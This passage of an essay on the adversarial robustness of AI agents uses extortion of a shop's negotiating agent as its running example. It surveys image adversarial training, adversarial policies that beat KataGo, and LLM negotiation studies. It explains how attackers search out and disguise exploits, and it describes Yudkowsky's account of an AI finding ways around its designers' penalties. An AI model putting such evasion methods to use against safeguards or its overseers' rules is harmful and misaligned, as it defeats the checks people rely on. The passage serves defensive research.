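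Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved similar limits for other kinds of data. The result closest to changing a few words covers changes to a few pixels. It applies to an image with n pixels drawn from a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of all possible images. The chance that the classifier already gets the image wrong, or that changing at most k pixels can make it do so, is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). U measures how tightly the class is clustered. It is 1 if the images are spread evenly over everything the pixels could show, and larger otherwise.

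With 10,000 pixels, 300 changes and U = 1, the chance is over 99.9%. If U is 10,000, the formula gives a number below zero, so it guarantees nothing. U is large for real images, which are strongly clustered because neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. Part of their evidence is that classifiers of handwritten digits were far harder to fool than classifiers of small colour photographs, which vary in more complicated ways, although both sets of pictures had about 3,100 dimensions.

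The theorems probably guarantee nothing about messages, because almost every random string of 200 words is nonsense and the messages people actually write are extremely clustered. The theorems also count changes without regard to meaning. Replacing six words out of 200 can turn a threat into an apology, which is no use to a counterparty. Even for images, geometry seems to be only part of the explanation. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that the average distance from an image of a handwritten digit to the nearest error could in principle be 6.59 for a classifier with a 1% error rate, but it was 1.3 for an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning that probably doesn't fully explain practical adversarial examples.

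Salvatore and colleagues applied the geometric argument to the network's own concepts rather than to the data. They sampled images that a network confidently labelled "cat" and measured how many independent directions the images varied in. Most of the images looked like static, and they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas photographs of cats vary in roughly 10 to 20. A concept that spans so many directions will lie close to any picture. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had concepts with fewer directions, but even the best had around 250.

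They expect something similar for language models but have not measured it. If they are right, a model's concept of an offer covers a vast amount of gibberish that no person would call an offer. Gibberish alone cannot coerce anyone, but a counterparty could add a line of it to a clear threat, making the model more likely to classify the whole message as an offer while the target still understands the harm. The feasibility constraint does not rule this out, although a simple check for unreadable text might.

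The idea of many weak cues seems to apply to messages better than the geometry does. A threat concept probably relies on cues such as an angry tone, a deadline, or the words "or else", each of which is weak evidence and easy to change. But the numbers in the 10,000-feature example won't apply. A writer has to change whole words, so they can't move a cue by 0.05, and replacing one word shifts many cues at once, some of them in the wrong direction for the counterparty. The cues are also far from independent, so there are fewer separate cues to add up.

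### A counterparty that wants money

Adversarial risk counts any error as a win for the opponent. An extortionist is choosier, because most errors earn it nothing.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models such opponents with a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects inputs. Contestant sees it and may then alter its own input, at a cost. In the paper's example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children do well on average. Parents who learn the rule can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change its input to gain acceptance only if the change costs less than 2.

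The shop's extortionist gains at most $100 from passing as an honest advertiser, so it will not spend more than that on disguising one message. The disguise may also spoil the threat. In their experiments on spam, Hardt and colleagues assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a link to malware, because the link was the point of the message. Similarly, a threat gets weaker as it gets vaguer, until the target no longer expects any harm. The feasibility constraint covers the extreme case, where the disguise works perfectly but the message is worthless.

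An extortionist will therefore ignore many of the agent's mistakes:

- The agent turns away an honest advertiser. The shop loses a good deal, but the extortionist gains nothing.
- The agent takes a threat for an offer and declines it anyway, perhaps because the price is over its limit.
- The agent would pay in response to a certain wording, but finding or using that wording costs more than the payment.

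Whether the remaining errors are worth exploiting also depends on things outside the classifier, such as the cost of carrying out threats that fail.

If Jury can predict the gaming, it can sometimes cancel it out. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the correct pass mark is 50, and Jury gets perfect accuracy by publishing 52. This could work if scores are whole numbers and everybody can add up to two points, because someone with 50 can then reach 52 while someone with 49 can reach only 51. In the same way, the shop's agent could demand more reassurance from every sender than an honest one would normally give. Honest advertisers would then have to provide the extra reassurance too.

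This only works if Jury knows roughly what a disguise costs. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for cases where the cost has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable in general. Nobody knows the costs of disguising threats, and a model that writes well can probably do it with almost no effort. Keeping the classifier secret helps only partly, since outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models a Contestant who has to estimate the classifier from examples.

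In experiments with images, an opponent with narrow aims was easier to withstand than a worst-case opponent, but only for a network that already had some defence. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, trained networks to sort small pictures into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand a worst-case opponent, was right on 79.8% of ordinary pictures and 45.5% of pictures that such an opponent had altered. Against opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each class, it averaged 69.9%. A network with no special training was right on 93.1% of ordinary pictures but scored 0% when the opponent wanted any label from a certain group, such as a vehicle for a picture of an animal.

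Defending only against the mistakes an opponent wants probably helps less with a threat concept than with a ten-class picture classifier. With ten classes, each picture has nine wrong labels, and if the opponent wants one of them, the developer can ignore the other eight. A threat has only one wrong label, "offer", which is the one the counterparty wants. The developer can safely ignore only the opposite mistake, in which the agent takes an honest offer for a threat. Even that mistake is harmless only to security, since the shop still loses the deal.

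Training a network against the aims its opponent is expected to have can make it less accurate against an opponent with other aims. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained another network only against opponents who wanted to turn animals into vehicles or vehicles into animals. Against the worst opponent of that type, it scored 73.4%, compared with 67.4% for the network with worst-case training. Against an opponent who would accept any error, it scored 33.4%, compared with 45.5% for the network with worst-case training. The shop could also face an opponent who would accept any error. A rival shop would like the agent to turn away good advertising, and it could send crude threats in an honest advertiser's name until the agent refused everything the advertiser wrote.

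## What image classifiers and Go programs show

In *adversarial training*, developers search for a model's errors before opponents do and train the model on what they find. Researchers have used it on image classifiers for more than ten years, and on programs that play the board game Go since 2022. The models became much harder to fool, but people who searched again kept finding new errors.

### Adversarial training on images

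Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in 2013, when they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on a picture. To find an adversarial change, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues adjusted the pixels in a single step and trained networks on the altered pictures.

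Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the attack and the defence as a single problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, δ is the alteration, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. No pixel may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its full range. The adversarial risk is the average, across pictures, of the largest error that an allowed alteration can cause, and the developer looks for the weights that minimize it.

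Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search. The search starts from a random alteration to the picture. In each of ten rounds, it calculates which direction increases the error for each pixel, moves every pixel 2/255 in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The network then trains on the altered picture with its original label. With the search, a training step takes about nine times as much computation.

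The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on each network and reports how many pictures the network still classifies correctly.

| Network | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
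| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' own network, which still holds the record. When Bunzel (2026) reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*, its newest entry was from 2024. Progress had already slowed by then, although researchers may also have moved on to other problems.

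Part of the remaining 26% is due to invalid pictures rather than errors by the network. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 review the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. They classed 727 as invalid because the alteration had made the original subject unrecognizable or turned it into something else. For example, a picture labeled "horse" might now look like another animal to everyone.

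Assuming people would correctly classify every picture that the network did, they would score about 90% on the whole test, about 17 points more than the network. Without the invalid pictures, they would score 96% and the network 79%, again a gap of about 17 points. However, the test was easier for people because the attack searched for the network's mistakes, not theirs.

More computing power alone probably won't close this gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, fitted curves to the results, and estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times what their record-setting network used. Extrapolating this far can't give a precise figure, and a better training method would change it, but the estimate suggests that the methods of 2024 were far from matching people.

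### What the remaining gap implies

CIFAR-10 is a small problem, and the developers knew the attacker's rules in advance. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) reports about 9,000 papers on attacks against image classifiers, none of which offers a satisfactory lasting defence. Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. With 100 classes instead of ten, the top network on RobustBench classifies 75% of ordinary pictures correctly and 43% of attacked ones.

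An accuracy of 74% under attack is also less safe than it sounds, because it is an average over pictures that the attacker could not choose. An attacker who could choose would need to try only about four pictures to find one that works. An extortionist has this freedom, since it can change the harm it threatens, the sum it wants and the story it tells.

Adversarial training has nevertheless done better than most alternatives. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how researchers broke ten methods for detecting altered inputs, then seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, then all thirteen defences in a later study. Each time, they used *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for the particular defence. The ten detection methods most closely resemble a separate classifier that screens the shop's messages for threats.

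Adaptive attacks can also lower a good score later. One network on RobustBench got 71% of pictures right under the standard attacks, but only 64% once someone added pictures that fooled a related network. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label, but that size is typically smaller than changes that people can't see.

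Robustness to one type of attack doesn't carry over well to others. A network that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. So training an agent on known disguises for threats may not protect it, since the next counterparty can use a different kind.

Making networks more robust also lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures, as Tsipras and colleagues' model predicts. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with undefended networks of exactly the same design and found that the RobustBench networks were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the test. These numbers are rough because the undefended figures come from various published sources with different training recipes.

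### An opponent that beats KataGo

Image classifiers are not much better than people at recognizing pictures, so perhaps they are fragile because they aren't good enough yet. Go lets us test this because KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to enclose more territory. They remove each other's stones from the board by completely surrounding them.

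In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game heavily, won the second after nearly five hours, and won the third, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

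KataGo learned by playing against itself (*self-play*). Its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising ones. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use its weights. Each program played repeatedly against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weaker ones and moving to stronger ones as it won. It learned only from its own side of these games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a sensible player wouldn't make.

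Training their first program took 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), 0.13% of the amount used to train KataGo. The program won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this tactic, and the program lost all of the next 1,000 games.

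But when they repeated the training against the patched KataGo, they found a completely different trick. This took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new program plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Even with 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

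The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

### Why nobody had noticed, and how people copied it

KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it as a training partner. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness, so years of natural data from ordinary games had not revealed it. Self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that come up in its games, but a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that all the copies misjudge. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned to judge whether a group of stones is safe piece by piece, which works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings.

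Once the program had found the trick, people could use it without a computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring trick against several other leading Go programs.

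This way of beating Go programs apparently still works. In August 2026, Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that the top programs lose to someone who "plays dumb", even when the program has a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reported the livestream, describes Ke making a chaotic series of moves that the program follows until it collapses. There are no published games to check his claim against, but it fits what the researchers found.

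### Three defences

An amateur can learn in minutes to watch out for the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of teaching KataGo to do the same. They then trained new opponents against each defended program, using the same method as before.

KataGo's developer had already added a defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made positions containing a ring, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original ring-building program stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, using 8% as much compute as the defence had, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Another opponent, using 6% as much compute as the defence, won in a new way: KataGo keeps giving away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

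For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this over nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network in case the weakness came from it. They used a vision transformer, which relies less on small patches of the board, and the resulting program played at roughly the level of top humans.

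| Defence | New opponent's trick | Defender's visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last opponent of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
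| Nine-round arms race | Ring, same new opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The arms race clearly helped the defender. The newly trained opponent was trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, and it won almost no games when the defender searched more. But the last opponent in the series, trained with 26% of the defender's compute, still won 42% of its games against a defender that searched far more than it needs to outplay any human.

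KataGo seems to have learned each version of the trick separately. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a person defends against all of them in the same way. After training, KataGo could defend against the versions it had trained on and still lose to a new one. A threat concept could fail in the same way if the agent learned to refuse a "reputation maintenance fee" and a "review insurance premium" without learning what they have in common.

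Since these results were published, nobody appears to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained opponents. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to build one, though, either by training against far more attacks or by changing how the programs learn, for example by having them play a varied population of opponents.

### Whether ability brings robustness

FAR.AI, the nonprofit where several of the Go researchers worked, generalized from such cases in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay argues that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average ability, in which case even very advanced AI systems would probably be exploitable.

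The essay reaches this conclusion by ruling out more hopeful explanations. One is that image classifiers failed only because they were less capable than people, but KataGo is superhuman and fails too. Go should even have been an easy case, since a Go program's whole purpose is to withstand an opponent. Another explanation is that KataGo failed because it is narrow, but language models are general, and the essay cites a 2022 study in which they remained exploitable after a good deal of adversarial training. Many safeguards for language models have since stopped known attacks but failed once testers adapted to them.

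The argument supports the claim that ability doesn't guarantee robustness better than the claim that robustness will always lag. The essay notes that greater ability often helps, for instance when image classifiers are pretrained on more data. It also leaves open that a system might become robust once it is both general and as capable as a person. In Go, more search and more adversarial training both increased the resources needed to beat KataGo, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training might make beating it impractical.

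The essay gave a 20% chance that someone solves the problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that it happens afterwards, and 35% that it never happens. These are guesses from March 2023, when language models were much weaker than those that now work as agents. But as recently as March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues warned that getting AI to behave as intended on every possible text and picture may be even harder than stopping adversarial examples, which researchers had not managed in a decade of work.

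### How far the comparison with threats holds

An attack can succeed even when the attacker can't make tiny changes, such as altering a pixel by 3%. Neither words nor Go moves allow changes like that, but a program still beat KataGo when all it could do was place stones and pass like any other player. It didn't need KataGo's weights. It found the ring trick by trial and error, using the score after every game to tell whether it was improving. A counterparty with a language model can search for wordings in much the same way, if it gets feedback that good.

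A more important difference is who supplies the correct answers. In the formula for adversarial training, the label y stays the same when the picture changes, because the change is tiny. In Go, the rules determine who won. A computer can therefore produce millions of training examples without asking anybody. But if it rewrites a threat, the result could be another threat, a real offer, or a message that no longer conveys any harm, and somebody has to decide which. The 727 invalid pictures show that labels can be wrong even after small changes. Labels would be wrong far more often with threats, where two people in Smith and colleagues' study disagreed about nearly one conversation in four.

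A developer could avoid some of this by setting the facts of the scenario first. For example, the scenario could state that the counterparty hired the false reviewers, and the search could vary only what the counterparty writes. Every feasible message would then count as a threat, however friendly it sounds. The agent would train on disguised threats that are reliably labeled, but only in scenarios the developer thought of.

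The search also requires a system to practise against. Wang and colleagues' program could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as it liked. If the shop's agent runs on a model that anyone can download, a counterparty has almost the same advantage and lacks only the owner's private instructions. If the model isn't available, the counterparty has to practise on a different one, and what works there may not work on the shop's agent. In Go, the ring-building program won only 6.1% of its games against one superhuman program it had never trained against, and 3.5% against another.

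People did much better against unfamiliar programs because they understood the idea and could adapt it. Keeping the shop's agent secret would therefore help more against an odd string of words that happens to work on one model than against a general method, such as posing as a helpful third party. A capable language model could adapt a method like that to a new target, as the Go expert did.

The frozen copy also made the defender's position worse than it has to be. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack takes little compute once the attack is known. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. They suggest that a defence might work better if it updated while the attacker was still learning. A developer who updated the shop's agent every day could make each new disguise useless quite quickly.

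But the developer first has to find out about the attack. A lost game of Go is obvious, and the researchers gave their game records to KataGo's developer. Suppose instead that the shop's agent pays $100 to calm some angry reviewers, and no false reviews appear. In the log, the payment looks like a sensible purchase that worked. Developers would catch the clumsy disguises and add them to the training data, but the best ones could keep working for a long time.

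Finally, bargaining is harder to defend than Go in one way, because it isn't a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Go program can, at least in principle, become more robust without playing worse in normal games, but an agent that becomes more suspicious of every message will turn away honest advertisers.

In other ways, the shop's agent is better off than KataGo. KataGo can lose a game through one blunder, and it can't walk away from a strange position. The agent can decline, ask for evidence, or pass the message on to the owner, and its spending limit caps the loss from a mistake. By the standard in FAR.AI's essay, robustness would count as solved even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into giving up 10% more in a trade. A win rate in Go can't show whether an agent meets that standard, because it measures how often the defender fails, not how much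 it loses. The shop can tolerate losing $100 once, but a counterparty that can repeat the trick every week will take $5,200 a year.

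## How much the capability gap matters

An opponent doesn't have to be better than its target at the target's own job to beat it. For example, a program that loses to amateurs at Go beat KataGo. The shop's owner may still worry about an extortionist with a far better model. Whether the owner should worry depends on how the model is better, because "better" covers at least four advantages, and a counterparty can have some without the others.

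### Four meanings of "more capable"

*General ability* is how well a model does across many kinds of tasks, which is roughly what benchmarks measure. It helps a counterparty tell a believable story, keep the details consistent over a long exchange, and think of approaches that no one has listed.

*Search budget* is how many messages the counterparty can draft and test before it runs out of time or money. A weak model with a large budget can find a wording that a strong model with a single attempt would miss. But extra drafts help little if they repeat the same few ideas, so a large budget can't fully replace the variety that comes with ability.

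*Access* is how closely the counterparty can examine the target. If it has the weights, it can calculate which changes to a message push the model towards a mistake, as attackers do with images. If it can run a copy, it can test drafts in private. If it can only reach the live agent, every test is a message that the owner might read.

*Skill at modelling the target* is the ability to predict how the target will react to a message without sending it. Suppose one draft in a thousand would get through, and the counterparty can send only ten before the shop blocks it. Ten random drafts give it a 1% chance of getting a message through. If it can predict the target well enough to discard 99% of the drafts that would fail and keep all those that would work, about one in eleven of the remaining drafts will work. Sending ten of those gives it a 61% chance.

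These advantages often come separately. A copy of the target has no lead over it in general ability, but may predict it better than a much stronger model from another developer could. A former employee who kept the agent's private instructions has access, but perhaps no other advantage. Someone with the best model in the world may not know which model the shop uses, and gets only one attempt if the shop blocks every sender whose first message looks wrong. Benchmarks measure only general ability, so the shop can still be exposed even if its model scores much higher than the attacker's.

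### Blocking one proposal leaves its neighbours

The argument that the gap is decisive rests mostly on general ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, described the underlying problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose designers ask an AI to make people happy, find that it plans to give everyone heroin, and add a penalty for doing so. The AI still has the same reason for choosing heroin, so it will probably settle on some other chemical or trick that has almost the same effect and that the penalty doesn't cover. The designers add another penalty, and the same thing happens whenever the AI gains new options.

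Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that searches for ways around its own designers' rules, but his argument extends naturally to a counterparty because it requires only a search with a fixed aim. Say the developer trains the shop's agent to refuse "pay $100 or I publish false reviews". The counterparty still wants $100, so it claims to write on behalf of angry reviewers who need calming. The developer adds that story to the training data, and the counterparty comes back as a reputation consultant whose forecast of bad reviews always comes true for shops that don't hire it.

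At each step, the developer can label only the kinds of proposal its side has thought of. A more capable counterparty can think of more kinds, including some unlike anything in the training data. The developer can narrow this difference by having a strong model invent disguises for threats during training. The gap that matters is then between the counterparty and whatever generated the training examples, and the target itself may be weaker than both.

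*Nearest unblocked strategy* lists conditions under which the problem should recur. Something has to be searching for strategies, as an extortionist clearly is. The domain also has to be too rich for anyone to check every option similar to a blocked one, as is the case with messages. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, designers who forbid the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them works like the center.

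The remaining condition is that the designers lack an exact test for what they want. Nobody could list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because it can test exactly for checkmate. Designers have no such test for "poisonous", because the boundary between poisonous molecules and the rest is hopelessly complicated.

A learned concept of a threat seems to be only partly vulnerable to a more capable counterparty. The definition of a threat is short and exact, much like that of checkmate. If the agent always knew the baseline, meaning what would have happened anyway, it could see through a new disguise just by comparing two outcomes. But it has to infer the baseline from what it knows, and some of that comes from the counterparty. The capability gap therefore matters most for the agent's beliefs about the baseline. There are endless ways to distort those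 beliefs, and blocking one does little to stop the others.

Yudkowsky also points out that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses very often move to one that barely complies with the law. The comparison supports the claim that substitutes exist, but it also suggests a limit. If the counterparty was already using its best message, any substitute is worse for it. After ten disguises are blocked, the eleventh may work so rarely that nobody bothers to send it. The argument doesn't establish how quickly the remaining options get worse.

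### Judging a proposal and inventing one

The target only has to judge one message at a time, which is often easier than inventing the disguise. Most people couldn't devise a clever fraud but can see what is wrong with one when they ask who gets the money. Similarly, the shop's agent could ask of every proposal what will happen if the agent refuses, and who will have caused that outcome.

The checker's advantage depends on having the facts. Checking a sum is easier than setting a hard one, but a counterparty can invent a group of angry reviewers in one sentence, and the checker might need a week to find out whether they exist.

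Weak models sometimes accept losing deals even when they have all the information they need to avoid them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each had the formula for its own profit and an instruction not to accept a loss. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the weakest three still agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle three and zero for the top three.

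In 109 of the 138 mistaken calculations, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The buyer had to estimate its sales under uncertain demand, while the seller only had to multiply the quantity by a unit cost. Nearly all the bad contracts came from two older models that don't reason before they answer. A third model in the weakest group does reason, and its rate was only 2.9%.

As the models improved, they went from unreliable to almost perfect at comparing a proposal with a known alternative. The definition of a threat requires the same comparison once the baseline is known. Both sides had true numbers, so the figures don't show how well the models would do if the other side lied about the baseline.

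A more capable target should also be harder to fool in general. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports, from tests on more than 600 pairs of models, that attacks succeed much less often when the target is the more capable model. The owner can't choose the extortionist's model but can choose the shop's, so this is one of the few parts of the problem the owner can fix by paying for a more capable model.

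A more capable target has one disadvantage: more messages could coerce it, because it understands hints. A weak agent can't give in to a veiled threat that it fails to notice, such as "shops that don't hire me tend to have bad luck." But a more capable agent is also more likely to recognize such a message as a threat, and presumably this second effect is usually larger.

### When it helps to be predictable

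The target may benefit if the counterparty can predict it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that when one side predicts much better than the other, the worse predictor gains because the other side can see its commitments, which in effect lets the worse predictor move first.

In the shop's case, suppose the counterparty runs a copy of the agent and sends it a thousand threats, and the copy refuses every time. The counterparty then knows that a real threat would gain it nothing, so it has no reason to send one. A counterparty that couldn't predict the agent might threaten the shop just to find out whether it would give in, and the shop might get the false reviews. The shop's agent can't look inside the counterparty, so it has less reason to believe that the counterparty has bound itself to carry out the threat.

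The essay calls the general question open. When both sides can predict each other, the counterparty might equally well commit to carrying out its threats, and the target, foreseeing this, might decide to give in. The essay also suggests that a "dumb" policy of never giving in could do better than a clever one, because a clever agent might let a clever opponent argue it out of its position.

An agent with a learned threat concept can commit only to refusing what it recognizes as a threat, which leaves a gap in the argument that being predictable protects the shop. A counterparty with a copy of the agent can see that it refuses a thousand open threats but pays the reputation consultant, whose demand it doesn't recognize as a threat. The copy deters a counterparty whose search budget is too small to find such holes in the concept, but it helps one with a budget large enough to find them.

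### Unequal models at the bargaining table

Ordinary bargaining gives some idea of how much an outmatched agent loses. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with nobody approving the deals. The agents traded in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

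For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect.

The owners didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Losing an eighth of the price is tolerable, but an owner who can't detect that loss won't be quick to replace the agent, and might not notice a larger loss either.

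Liang and Xu also paired a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model. This is the share of the joint profit that went to the buyer:

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles, but its advantage was larger as the seller. Against GPT-5.2, using the weaker model instead of the stronger one worsened the buyer's result by less than three points and the seller's by more than 14. The stronger seller got a better price largely by holding out longer.

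General ability was a poor guide to how well models from different developers bargained. When the three developers' top models played each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the profit as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Gemini opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the profit for itself, and Qwen tended to answer with a price that covered its costs plus a margin. Bargaining style varies between models in ways their rank doesn't predict. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' attackers differed far more in how readily they threatened than in how often they won.

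Known differences in patience affected the split more than differences in model ability. Liang and Xu set how much each agent lost with every round of delay and told both agents both figures. In the matches between OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was the patient one and about 26% when the seller was. Choosing the stronger model shifted the split by at most about 17 points. A real counterparty wouldn't believe an agent just because it called itself patient, so the shop can't get this advantage just by changing a prompt. But the result suggests that an agent in a strong position can still do well with the weaker model.

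All nine models also settled closer to an even split than theory predicts for perfectly rational players. An impatient buyer got 40% when theory predicted 13%. This habit protects the weaker side in a sale, but in extortion it would help the counterparty, because meeting a $100 demand halfway costs the shop $50 that it didn't owe.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, also found that the target's own qualities matter most. Bargaining behavior varied two to eight times as much between agents as it did for the same agent across six families of counterpart. This doesn't rule out a counterparty that searches for an agent's weak points, but it means the owner's choice of agent is likely to matter more than which counterparty happens to write to it.

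### A small model trained to bargain

General ability can also matter less than practice. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to haggle as a buyer over real Amazon products. The seller was a copy of the original model. The buyer's only feedback was a score for the result, equal to the share of the range between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget that it kept. Ending without a deal scored 0, and going over budget scored below 0.

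The researchers then compared it with much larger models, first against an ordinary seller and then against more difficult ones. One was an insulting seller told to use threats and harsh language, and another was an unyielding seller that refused nearly every offer.

| Buyer | Parameters | Ordinary seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller | GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 30 billion | 0.766 | 0.499 | 0.117 | 0.408 |
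| Same model before training | 30 billion | 0.013 | −0.158 | −0.369 | −0.274 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | undisclosed | 0.402 | 0.126 | −0.001 | 0.182 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.342 | 0.067 | −0.069 | 0.106 |

The trained model scored about seven times as high as Kimi-K2-Thinking against the insulting seller, even though Kimi-K2-Thinking has more than 30 times as many parameters. It also did better than GPT-5.4 did against a seller played by GPT-5.4, an opponent the trained model had never faced in training.

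The trained model had mostly learned to start low and raise its offers slowly. For a beauty product with a list price of $70 and a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and went up to its full $56 on its next turn. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30. Early in training, it had bargained so hard that sellers kept walking away, and it took many more rounds of practice to learn to keep them talking.

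These sellers weren't extorting anyone, whatever language they used. A buyer that walked away scored 0, so no seller could leave it worse off than if they had never met. The table measures how well a buyer resists pressure, which a buyer can do without any concept of a threat.

The insulting seller differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions, yet it cut GPT-5.4's score by more than two thirds. The trained model's score fell by about a third. Apparently, a counterparty can gain a lot against a highly capable target without becoming more capable itself, and the target can recover much of the loss by training on the particular task.

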